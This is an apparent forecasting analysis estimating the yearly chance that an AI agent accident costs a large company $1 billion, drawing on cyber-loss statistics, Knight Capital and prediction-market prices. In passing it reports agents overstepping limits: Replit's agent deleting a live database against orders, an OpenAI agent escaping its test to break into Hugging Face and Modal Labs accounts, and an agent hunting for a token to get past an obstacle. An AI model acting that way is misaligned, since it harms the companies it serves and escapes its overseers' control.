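The records contain no accident that meets all seven Manifold conditions, so a forecaster can't get a base rate by dividing the number of accidents by the number of years. A forecaster can instead estimate the probability in four indirect ways. The estimates below cover a whole year, such as 2027, under the same conditions as the 2026 question. They give the chance that a qualifying accident happens, whether or not anyone can prove it by the deadline.

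Most of the calculations use the Poisson model, which assumes that accidents occur independently at an average rate of λ per year. The probability of at least one accident in a year is then P = 1 − e^(−λ). For rare events P is nearly equal to λ, so a rate of 0.05 gives a probability of 4.9%. At higher rates P falls further below λ, and a rate of 1 gives 63%.

### Starting from zero accidents

Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has occurred in S of T trials, the rule gives a chance of (S + 1)/(T + 2) that it will occur in the next trial. The estimate depends on the length of a trial, which it should not. After two years without an accident, the estimated chance of one in the third year is 1/4, or 25%, if each trial is a year, but 32% if each trial is a month.

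Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, solve this problem by treating time as continuous. The forecaster starts with a prior, which is a spread of beliefs about λ before seeing the record. A convenient choice is a gamma prior with density proportional to λ^(a−1), where a smaller shape a puts more weight on very low rates. The chance of seeing no accidents in T years is e^(−λT), so after T such years the density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−λT). Averaging e^(−λ), the chance of one more quiet year, over these beliefs gives (T/(T + 1))^a. The chance of an accident is therefore:

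P = 1 − (T/(T + 1))^a

For T = 2, this is 4% if a is 0.1, 18% if a is 0.5, and 33% if a is 1. The last two values of a are common choices. The record is the same in each case, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend the equivalent of a = 1 when no accident has happened yet, which amounts to adding one imaginary accident to the record. They warn that this is too aggressive when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short, and both conditions hold here. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes a similar objection to the original rule, which gives an unprecedented event a 50% chance in the first period. It suggests using reference classes or common sense to choose a lower starting probability.

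Growing use of agents makes the problem worse. T should measure past exposure in units of the coming year's exposure, because a year with few agents is weak evidence about a year with many. If exposure doubles every year, the last year counts as half a year and the year before as a quarter, so two years of records give a T of 0.75. If exposure grows tenfold every year, they give a T of 0.11.

| Shape of the prior | Constant exposure (T = 2) | Doubling every year (T = 0.75) | Tenfold growth every year (T = 0.11) |
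|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 4% | 8% | 21% |
| a = 0.5 | 18% | 35% | 69% |
| a = 1 | 33% | 57% | 90% |

The 90% in the corner is implausibly high. Rapid growth makes past records nearly irrelevant, and without evidence the formula's probability approaches 100% because the prior gives so much weight to high rates.

A more sensible prior includes b imaginary years without an accident, which changes the formula to P = 1 − ((T + b)/(T + b + 1))^a and makes the average rate a/b before any data. With a = 0.5 and b = 25, the starting average rate is 2% a year. Two years without an accident lower the probability to 1.8%. Because the record of agents is so short, the result depends almost entirely on the basis for the 2%.

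### How often accidents happen and how much they cost

Another approach is to count smaller losses and estimate what share of them would reach $1 billion. Large losses often roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the number above a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. If N losses a year exceed m, the number exceeding a larger amount x is N × (m/x)^α. The exponent α is called the tail index, and a lower value means huge losses are more common.

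Suppose agents cause 50 losses a year above $1 million each, a number invented for illustration. With a tail index of 1, one in a thousand of those losses exceeds $1 billion, so λ is 0.05 and the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 5%. With an index of 0.7, λ is 0.40 and the chance is 33%.

Neither index looks unreasonable at first. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. But they measured personal identities lost per event, and a breach of ten million records doesn't necessarily cost ten times as much as a breach of one million.

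Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated the index for dollar losses. They used two databases of publicly reported losses, Advisen's and SAS's, and separated malicious events from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental data disclosure. The negligent events match the Manifold question better because they involve no attacker.

For these, the index was 0.64 in Advisen and 1.15 in SAS. With the invented 50 losses, the chance of a billion-dollar accident is 45% using the Advisen index and 2% using the SAS index. The Advisen index is itself very uncertain because it rests on the 34 largest losses. Its 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.94, which corresponds to probabilities from 99% down to 7%.

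The disagreement nearly disappears if the number of losses comes from the same database as the tail index:

| Negligent cyber losses since 2001 | Advisen | SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Events with a known cost | 357 | 516 |
| Cost exceeded by a quarter of them | $0.61 million | $16.3 million |
| Tail index | 0.64 | 1.15 |
| Expected number above $1 billion | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Expected number per year, over about 20 years | 0.04 | 0.06 |

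For SAS, the fourth row is 129 × (16.3/1,000)^1.15, where 129 is a quarter of the events. SAS includes only losses above $100,000, so its typical loss is much larger, but its tail is thinner. Both databases imply that carelessness with computers costs some company over $1 billion about once every 18 to 26 years.

This calculation is rough because it applies the tail index to the top quarter of losses, although Eling and colleagues fitted it to about the top tenth. Advisen also has a known cost for only 2% of its negligent events, and nobody knows how the costs of the other 98% compare.

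If the index is 1 or lower, the theoretical average loss is infinite. No company can lose an infinite amount, so the real curve must bend downward somewhere, perhaps before $1 billion for all but the largest firms. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a finite average loss in complaints to the French gendarmerie, which implies an index above 1, though a police database may contain few multinationals.

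To apply these figures to agents, the forecaster has to estimate how many expensive accidents agents will cause. SAS has about 26 negligent cyber losses above $100,000 per year. If agents caused as many, with the same spread of costs, the yearly chance of one above $1 billion would be about 5.5%. A quarter as many would give 1.4%, and three times as many would give 16%.

Most documented bills from runaway agents are around $50,000 or less, and OpenAI's investigation of its own agents is the only clear case in the tens of millions. Even a quarter of the SAS figure would mean about six accidents a year costing more than $100,000 each, which is more than the public record shows for 2026. But many costs never become public, and the number of accidents could grow quickly.

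### A check against the largest cyber losses

Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020), a study of extreme cyber losses from 2015 to 2019, starts from losses much closer to $1 billion. It found 56 incidents with known losses of at least $20 million. Five of these reached $1 billion, an average of one a year, which would make λ equal to 1 and the chance of at least one such loss in a given year 63%.

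But none of the five was an ordinary accident. Facebook's $5.1 billion loss came from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app developer passed on users' data. Experian and Equifax suffered data breaches. Merck and FedEx were both hit by NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, so the five losses had only four separate causes. Agents could produce similar clusters, since many companies run the same few models. For a given average number of accidents, clustering lowers the chance of having at least one.

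The study's nearest equivalent to an agent accident is a system failure, an outage caused by a program or machine breaking down. The study recorded only five, which together cost $485 million. If all five exceeded $20 million, the rate was one a year. A tail index of 1.15 then gives a 1.1% yearly chance of a system failure above $1 billion, and an index of 0.64 gives 7.9%. If the estimates of OpenAI's costs are right, agents also seem to have caused one loss of over $20 million in 2026, so the same arithmetic gives roughly 1% to 8% for agents.

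Larger companies have larger losses. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median loss at $603,000 for all companies and $2.2 million for those with revenue above $10 billion. The largest 5% of losses exceed $32 million for all companies and $266 million for those in the higher revenue group. If the higher group's losses follow a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, these figures imply that about 1.8% of its losses exceed $1 billion. If such companies had three agent accidents a year with a known cost, the chance of at least one loss above $1 billion in a year would be about 5%.

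That is probably too high, because most of the incidents in the study were attacks. By 2024, the median loss from accidental disclosure and insider misuse had fallen to $6,900. An agent emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong customer belongs with those cheap incidents, while an agent shutting down a payment system is closer to an expensive outage.

### Knight Capital

Software could ruin a company long before language models existed. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital started using new code for sending orders to the stock market. Staff had failed to install it on one of the company's servers, where an old function began sending orders without tracking whether customers' orders had already been filled. While processing 212 small customer orders, the system sent millions of orders and traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted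 stock and owed another $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. It lost over $460 million closing these positions.

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's shares fell by about three quarters in two days.

Knight's staff had switched the system on deliberately and meant no harm, and the system sent the orders without anyone's approval. The accident would also satisfy condition 5 through the fall in market value, although the direct loss was less than $500 million. It fails the Manifold question because Knight was worth only about $1 billion beforehand and its router contained no AI model.

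A larger firm could have lost more in the same way. Knight lost about $10 million a minute and at that pace would have lost $1 billion in 98 minutes. Its loss was about 7% of its $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that rate, a firm would need around $14.5 billion in such positions to lose $1 billion. A large bank or trading firm could build up positions of that size if nothing stopped its software.

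The size of the loss depended on what the software could buy and how long it ran, not on how intelligent it was. An AI agent with the same access could do the same damage. The SEC found that Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Spending limits and automatic shutoffs should work as well against AI agents as they do against older software.

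The frequency of such accidents carries over less well to AI agents. Knight's router repeated one mistake, while an agent can try several ways around an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for a token. But an agent that reads an error message may also notice that something is wrong and stop. Nobody has enough data to say which difference matters more.

### Billion-dollar losses in banking

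Banks have kept unusually good records of operational losses, which are losses caused by outside events or by failures of processes, systems or people. *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data 2026* (2026) describes a database of 1,292,110 such events, with €674 billion in losses, held by ORX, an association of financial firms. The average loss is about €520,000. Total losses fell to a five-year low in 2025, so there was no sign yet of a wave of expensive AI accidents in banking.

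The SAS database covers more than banks. Eling and colleagues found 12,551 negligent operational losses in it besides the cyber events. A quarter of them exceeded $28.4 million, and the tail index was 1.11. The same calculation as before gives about 60 losses above $1 billion in twenty years, or three a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the average loss in the data, $117 million, is well above the average this calculation implies.

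Three a year would make a billion-dollar loss almost certain, but most of these events are little like an accident caused by an AI agent. In *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (2020), Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues examined more than 700,000 losses at 74 large banks. They attribute much of the spike in losses after the 2008 financial crisis to the banks' earlier improper business practices. Fines for selling unsuitable mortgages, for example, are of little use in estimating how likely a program is to delete a database.

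Yearly loss totals also vary widely. *Top 10 operational risk losses of 2019* gives $56.9 billion for 2016, $28.2 billion for 2017, $42.1 billion for 2018 and $17.4 billion for 2019. At most 17 losses in 2019 could therefore have reached $1 billion. The causes it lists for that year include fraud, tax evasion and rogue trading.

Rogue trading may be the most useful comparison. Nick Leeson lost $1.3 billion at Barings, which destroyed the bank, and Jérôme Kerviel lost over $7 billion at Société Générale after evading its controls. Both used legitimate access in ways their employers had not authorized. An AI agent with trading authority could cause a similar loss, and condition 3 would exclude that loss only if a person had meant to cause harm. But banks already restrict what their traders can do because of cases like these, and an agent would normally face the same limits.

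### How often large companies lose half their value

A forecaster might also look up how often large companies lose half their value in a year. A simple model gives a rough estimate. It assumes that the logarithm of a company's share price changes over a year by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.30, which is typical for a large company. Losing at least half the value requires a fall of 0.69, or 2.3 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1%. With a standard deviation of 0.40, the probability is about 4%. Among 2,000 large companies, 20 to 80 would therefore end an ordinary year at half their starting value or less, and many more would in a market crash.

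These numbers are nearly useless for the Manifold question, which requires an agent to be the primary cause. Almost all such falls come from recessions, bad products or too much debt. The Cyentia Institute calls the link between breach announcements and share prices tenuous at best, and fewer than 5% of the extreme events in its 2020 study led to bankruptcy.

Knight is an exception because it was small. Its direct trading losses equaled 46% of its value. At a company worth $10 billion, the same proportion would be $4.6 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold. The bankruptcy and 50% fall criteria matter mainly when an accident destroys customers' trust without costing much directly. They probably add less than one percentage point to the yearly chance.

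### Multiplying the conditions

The last route starts with a broad group of incidents and multiplies by the share that meets each condition. The correct formula for three conditions is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Forecasters can easily forget "given A" and take each share from the full set of incidents. This treats the conditions as independent, which can give a very different answer.

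Suppose that next year agents are involved in 300 incidents with a known cost. This number is again invented, as are the shares below for company size, approval and primary cause. The 0.1% share comes from fitting a lognormal curve to the Cyentia Institute's figures for all companies.

| Condition | Share of all incidents | Share of those that meet the conditions above |
|---|---|---|
| Loss above $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
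| Company worth over $10 billion | 10% | 95% |
| Nobody used the agent to cause harm | 47% | 18% |
| Agent acted without approval | 60% | 50% |
| Agent's action was the primary cause | 70% | 70% |
| Expected accidents out of 300 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The first method gives a 0.6% chance and the second gives 1.8%. The largest error in the first method comes from company size. Perhaps only a tenth of all incidents happen at companies worth over $10 billion, but hardly any smaller company could lose $1 billion.

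The error about hostile use is in the opposite direction. Safety failures make up 47% of the harmful records in the Agent Incident Registry, but outsiders were involved in 82% of the extreme cyber events in Cyentia's 2020 study, which leaves 18% for everything else. The shares differ because thieves look for the largest sums they can reach, while accidents happen regardless of a system's value. A forecaster who used 47% would overestimate the chance of a huge accident without an attacker by a factor of 2.6.

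Accounting for human approval could raise or lower the estimate. Companies are more likely to require a human signature before a $2 billion payment than before a $200 refund, which would lower the share of very large accidents in which the agent acted alone. But an agent can do great damage through thousands of small steps that nobody would think to approve individually.

Splitting a question into many conditions also tends to make the answer too low, because people rarely give any single condition a probability close to 100%. Four conditions at 60% each leave 13% of the starting probability, while four at 80% leave 41%.

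The opposite mistake is to imagine many vivid accidents and treat them as likely. The number of disasters people can think of doesn't show how often disasters happen. Banks have to imagine rare disasters because their records contain so few. According to BIS's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk*, many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size. The scenarios may still have been realistic, since some were meant to cover events that might happen once in a century.

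### Growing numbers of incident reports

Reports of AI incidents are increasing, and it is tempting to extend the trend. One way to do so is Poisson regression, which models a count whose expected value grows by a constant percentage. A version fitted to the AI Incident Database lets the growth rate change in 2021, when reports began to rise faster. In simplified form:

log(expected incidents in year t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ × max(0, t − 2021)

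The coefficients β₁ and β₁ + β₂ are the growth rates before and after 2021. The full model gives recent years more weight and does not allow the projected total to fall. It projects 302 incidents in 2025 and 1,902 in 2030, or growth of about 45% a year. Its 90% interval for 2030 is about 1,250 to 2,500.

The modelers tested their model on past years, using only earlier data each time. It predicted 91 incidents for 2022, 120 for 2023 and 204 for 2024, and the actual counts were 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple extrapolation. However, all three predictions were too low, and three years are too few to test a five-year projection. The modelers also widened the intervals until they covered those three years, so the coverage is not independent evidence that the intervals are right.

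Even an accurate projection would be of limited use here, because the model counts a fake video and a ruined company as one incident each. A database could grow from 300 entries to 435 with no increase in very expensive accidents if all the new entries were minor complaints about chatbots. The model also projects that the largest category in 2030 will be malicious use, which condition 3 excludes.

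In cybersecurity, the number of losses and their size can change separately. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious events had grown exponentially over two decades with no clear change in how much each one cost, while the costs of negligent events had fallen in recent years. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) also found no distinct pattern between the frequency and severity of events.

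But losses can also grow. The Cyentia Institute found that the median cost of a security incident, adjusted for inflation, rose fifteenfold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to $2.9 million. Its data come from the successor to the Advisen database that Eling and colleagues used, and they run several years longer, covering the rise of ransomware. Over the same period, the yearly chance of an incident rose for small companies but fell by at least a third for those with revenue above $100 billion, which could most easily lose $1 billion.

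Insurers report conflicting trends too. A March 2026 article in Insurance Journal says that the average US cyber claim from Chubb's large customers doubled in 2025 to about $4.4 million. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports that the size of its claims fell by more than half in the first half of 2025, while their number stayed about the same. Each insurer sees only its own customers' claims, and a few large claims can change an average.

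Averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. A January article in Insurance Journal (2026) describes ransomware attacks that cost the retailer Marks & Spencer about £300 million and shut down production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, causing a £1.9 billion loss. The larger figure includes losses at suppliers and dealers, so the carmaker's own loss was smaller. Both cases would count as hostile use under condition 3.

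### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate for a full year is 1% to 10%, with about 3% as the best single figure.

The middle of the range assumes that agents cause about as many expensive accidents as ordinary carelessness with computers has, which gives 4% to 6%. In perhaps half of those accidents, the agent would have acted without approval and been the primary cause. The bottom of the range assumes a quarter as many accidents. The top assumes three times as many, with a somewhat larger share in which the agent acted alone, and adds a small amount for bankruptcies and falls in market value. The zero-accident formula's estimates of 18% or more deserve little weight because they come almost entirely from the prior.

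The estimate depends most on the number of expensive agent accidents, which accounts for a factor of twelve between its low and high ends. A single documented accident above $100 million would be very informative. If such accidents happened once a year, the tail indices for negligent losses would imply a 7% to 20% yearly chance of one above $1 billion.

The estimate also depends on the share of agents that act without approval, which is likely to rise as companies adopt automatic approval. If that share rose from half to three quarters, the estimate would rise from 3% to 4.5%.

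Including hijacked agents could change the estimate even more. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2019, cyber losses above $1 billion happened about once a year, and almost all of them involved outsiders. If a hijacked agent were the primary cause of one in twenty such losses, including them would add about five percentage points to the estimate, more than doubling it.

The 2026 question had 26 days left on December 5, so a yearly chance of 3% implies only about a 0.2% chance of a new accident in that time, and someone would still have to prove it before the market closed. Nearly all the remaining chance of a yes comes from accidents earlier in the year that are still secret and from the possibility that the creator counts the Binance theft.

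## What existing forecasts say and whether they agree

In April 2026, the Manifold company question stood at 21%, about seven times the 3% a year that past losses suggest. Other published forecasts may not help show which figure is closer to the truth, because their thresholds range from $100,000 to $200 billion and most also count deaths.

### The main forecasts

Metaculus forecasters submit probabilities, while Manifold traders place bets. Two of the forecasts below are for versions of the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, with different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* lists possible events, each with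 its own price. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, traders divide the probability among several levels of harm.

| Source | Event | Scope | Date | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | $1 billion loss, bankruptcy or halved value in 2026 | A large company's own agent | April 2026 | 7 | 21% |
| Manifold | Over $100 million in damage in 2026 | Loss of control of any AI system | April 2026; May 2026 | 23; 26 | 22%; 25% |
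| Manifold | $1 billion or 100 lives by the end of 2026 | Any advanced AI model, including some attacks | July 2025; October 2025 | 70; 71 | 34%; 25% |
| Manifold | Over $1 billion or 1,000 deaths within three days, by 2027 | AI system as the primary cause | December 2025 | 3 | 15% |
| Manifold | A death, a serious injury or over $100,000 in damage in 2025 | Misaligned agent | May 2025 | 27 for the whole list | 47% |
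| Manifold | $50 million in total losses in 2026 | AI impersonation of any kind on social media, disclosed by Fortune 500 companies | May 2026 | 6 | 74% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion before 2032 | AI malfunction | Early 2025; October 2025 | 135; 141 | 75%; 80% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion before 2032 | AI malfunction | Around the end of 2024; October 2025 | 36; 41 | 25%; 40% |
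| Forecasting Research Institute | 50 deaths or $100 billion by the end of 2050 | Any AI-driven event | May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters; public | 62%; 70%; 35% |

The 74% for impersonation says little about accidents, because it concerns fraud and adds up many small losses.

### Why the billion-dollar price fell

The price for $1 billion or 100 lives by the end of 2026 includes anything that happened in 2025. To get the chance for 2026 alone, assuming 2025 passes without a qualifying incident, one subtracts the 2025 price and divides by the chance that 2025 was quiet. The October prices give (0.25 − 0.08)/(1 − 0.08), or about 18%. The same calculation works for later years:

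| Year | Chance implied in July 2025 | Chance implied in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 18% |
| 2027 | 17% | 27% |
| 2028 | 15% | 16% |
| 2029 | 4% | 17% |
| 2030 | 36% | 24% |

The price for the end of 2026 fell from 34% to 25%. More than half of that fall came from the lower figure for 2025, as one would expect after a few quiet months. That change alone would have lowered the price to about 29%. The rest of the fall came from a lower estimate for 2026 itself.

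The July prices also imply that the risk would be 4% in 2029 and then jump to 36% in 2030. It's hard to think of a reason for such a jump, and it's more likely that nobody had corrected the prices. They were the same on Manifold in April, and people traded only about 100 mana in between. If 15% was the right price in April for the rest of 2025, the right price in July would have been only about 10%, assuming a steady risk.

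### Experts and Metaculus on larger disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would happen if it happened by 2050. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For experts, this implies:

P(by 2031) = P(by 2050) × P(by 2031, given that it happens by 2050) = 0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

The figure for superforecasters is 17.5%. Spread evenly over about five years, the experts' 16% is between 3% and 4% a year.

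This calculation multiplies two medians, so its result may differ from the median of the experts' own probabilities for 2031. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance of happening by 2050, and give the 2031 timing a 60%, 10% and 25% chance if it does. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to 16%. But multiplying each expert's own two numbers gives 12%, 6% and 23%, with a median of 12%.

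The survey's estimate is close to the 3% estimate for the company question mostly by coincidence. The survey's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion is much easier to reach through deaths than through money. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question values each death at $10 million, which makes 50 deaths equivalent to $500 million, or 1/200 of $100 billion. A fatal failure at a power company could therefore count in the survey even if it cost the company far less than $1 billion. Forecasters most often expected the event to result from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

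Metaculus forecasters are much more pessimistic. Their median forecast for 100 deaths or $1 billion was 75% in early 2025, although the mean was 64%. The median had reached 80% by October, when Metaculus displayed it alongside dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), an older question about AI cyberattacks.

Any malfunction that meets Metaculus's higher threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage also meets the survey's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The survey's event should therefore be at least as likely over the same period, especially since it also covers attacks and weapons. But the Metaculus forecast was 40% for the period before 2032, and the survey implies about 16% by 2031. If "by 2031" means the start of that year, adding the missing year raises the survey's figure only to about 19%.

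The two groups of forecasters disagree. The survey is probably the better guide because it is newer and its panel did not choose which question to answer. The 41 people on Metaculus did, and people who already worry about AI disasters may be more likely to answer questions about them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems more pessimistic still. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered questions over several rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody took new measures. With 18 risks at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if the risks were independent, and 10% if the catastrophes all happened together or not at all.

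The study's events also differ from an accident at one company. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The risks include growing inequality and environmental damage, which would usually build up over years. The published probabilities are averages, so a few very high expert estimates can raise them considerably.

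### A tenfold threshold and a one-point difference

On April 19, 2026, the Manifold price for a loss of control costing over $100 million was 22%. The company question, which had a $1 billion threshold, had a price of 21% that day.

Losses above $1 billion are normally much rarer than losses above $100 million. The tail indices for negligent cyber losses, 0.64 and 1.15, show roughly how large the difference should be if both questions covered the same kinds of accident:

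| Tail index | Chance of $1 billion if 22% is right for $100 million | Chance of $100 million if 21% is right for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 5.5% | 64% |
| 1.15 | 1.7% | 96% |

The 22% figure therefore implies a price of about 2% to 6% for the company question, and the 21% figure implies that a $100 million accident is more likely than not.

The company question's price also looks too high next to that of a broader Manifold question with the same $1 billion threshold. In October 2025, prices on the broader question implied an 18% chance that AI would cause $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths in 2026. That question covers incidents involving aircraft, buildings, weapons and some cyberattacks, regardless of who is harmed. Metaculus' 80% chance before 2032 works out to about 23% a year for a similarly broad set of events. The company question's price is slightly higher than the broader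 Manifold question's. It should be much lower, because nearly every accident that cost a company $1 billion under the Manifold criteria would also count in the broader question. The prices are six months apart, but nothing in the public record of those months would explain such a large change.

Three traders had bet a total of 86 mana on the market based on Carlini's question. Its prices imply a 35% chance of more than $100 million or 100 deaths, 15% for more than $1 billion or 1,000 deaths, 10% for more than $10 billion or 10,000 deaths, and 5% for more than $100 billion or 100,000 deaths. The probabilities correctly fall as the thresholds rise, but they imply a tail index of about 0.4 for the first step and 0.2 for the second, which makes enormous disasters far more common, relative to large ones, than they are in the cyber loss data. The market's expected value is 142,000 deaths or $142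 billion, nearly all of it from the top category.

### Scope, thin trading and misresolution

Differences in scope explain little of the one-point gap. The company question is broader than the loss-of-control question in one important way, because it counts incidents in which an agent worked as designed, and it also counts bankruptcies and large falls in market value. But it excludes smaller companies, harm to outsiders, robots and ordinary trading algorithms, all of which the loss-of-control question can cover. For scope alone to explain the gap, the company question would have to cover roughly 4 to 13 times as many billion-dollar accidents as the loss-of-control question, and it probably covers fewer.

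Thin trading is a better explanation. By April, people had traded 922 mana on the company question, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers a new user. Someone who put the chance at 3% could buy a NO share for 0.79 mana and expect to get back 0.97, a profit of 23% by the end of the year. In a busy market with real money, traders would buy NO until the market's probability fell. One of the few people discussing the company question wrote that they were still holding off on a position. The loss-of-control question was also thinly traded, and it rose from 22% to 25% in three weeks while traders added only about 100 mana.

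Traders may also have based their bets on a general feeling that AI will cause some disaster this year, without paying much attention to the seven conditions. That would explain why questions with such different thresholds and victims all had prices near 20%.

The chance that the market resolves incorrectly can explain some of the gap between 21% and 3%, but probably not much. For it to explain the whole gap, traders would have to expect about a one in five chance that the market would resolve yes without a qualifying accident. If they expected a more ordinary 3% chance of that, the price would be about 6%.

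The rules for borderline cases matter more in Manifold's $1 billion question. Its creator plans to resolve a year as N/A, which cancels the bets, if it has borderline incidents but no clear one. The price should then equal the chance of yes given that the bets aren't cancelled. If the chances were 10% for yes, 20% for N/A and 70% for no, the right price would be 10/80, or 12.5%. The creator has also suggested resolving borderline years at 50%, which would make the right price 20%. Two traders who agree about the risk but expect different rules could therefore disagree about the price by 7.5 percentage points.

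So the 21% deserves little weight. A forecaster who gave it a tenth of the weight and gave the rest to the 3% estimate from loss records would arrive at about 5%. Some of the seven traders may have had good reasons to think that agents are more dangerous than past losses suggest, but we can't learn those reasons from the price.

All of these prices also predate the Hugging Face break-in. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) describes an agent that escaped its test and also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. The loss-of-control question covers this kind of behavior. The rough estimate of $35 million to $50 million for OpenAI's investigation is a third to a half of the $100 million threshold, so other costs could plausibly make up the difference. The break-in should therefore have raised the price of the loss-of-control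 question much more than the price of the company question.

### Forecasts with known answers

On Manifold's 2025 list, a serious incident could be a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 in damage. The creator required unambiguous proof that a misaligned agent had acted "maliciously and intentionally". A commenter objected that nothing would ever resolve yes under that requirement, and that the result would reflect the resolver more than AI.

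The Replit deletion two months later shows the problem. The list also had an item, at 46%, for a cybersecurity incident caused by a misaligned agent, which could include deleting important data from a live system. Replit's agent deleted a live database against clear orders, but nobody showed that it meant any harm, so a strict resolver would have to answer no, although many people would consider this a clear case of a misaligned agent.

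Another market, Manifold's *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*, took its title from a prediction for 2025 by the investor Rob Toews, and its creator promised to resolve it according to Toews's own verdict. On October 30, 2025, the price was 40%. One trader wrote that they would have bet it down to 20% if the criteria had been stricter and Toews had not been the judge.

*Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions* (Toews, 2025) marked the prediction wrong, despite the worry about a generous verdict, and this counts as a no under the market's rule. Toews considered a case in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude to attack other organizations, but rejected it because people had set the goals. With that outcome, a forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the trader's 20%.

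Metaculus forecasters' final forecasts were accurate on two older questions about cyberattacks involving AI, both of which resolved no. They ended at 0.5% on dschwarz and will_aldred's question about whether people would widely attribute an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion to an AI cyberattack before 2025. On Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), 132 forecasters ended at 0.4%. But hardly any time was left for an attack by then, so these forecasts don't show how well anyone could have predicted the answer a year earlier.

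### A question about the number of reports

Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) avoids nearly all of these disputes. The question, from the drug company Roche, is how many healthcare incidents and hazards the OECD monitor will show for February through May 2026. The resolver adds up four monthly totals from a chart and doesn't need to decide who caused an incident or what it cost.

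The same months had 59 entries in 2024 and 103 in 2025, an increase of 75%. Another 75% increase would bring the total to about 180, but on the question's opening day, forecasters gave only a 2% chance to 165 or more and a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134. They evidently expected growth to slow sharply.

The count can rise without any increase in accidents, because the monitor includes some news stories about research. Two entries from February 2026 are examples. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) covers a study in which the system underestimated medical emergencies, and OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Give Inaccurate and Risky Health Advice* (2026) covers a study that found wrong diagnoses and bad advice. The monitor's AI-generated explanations label both as incidents, partly because such advice could harm patients. More studies of medical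 chatbots would therefore raise the total even if the chatbots were improving.

The OECD site listed about 15,355 entries across the whole monitor in late May 2026 and about 18,935 around November 10, an increase of roughly 21 a day. The OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all AI news, so some of the growth may reflect more reporting about AI.
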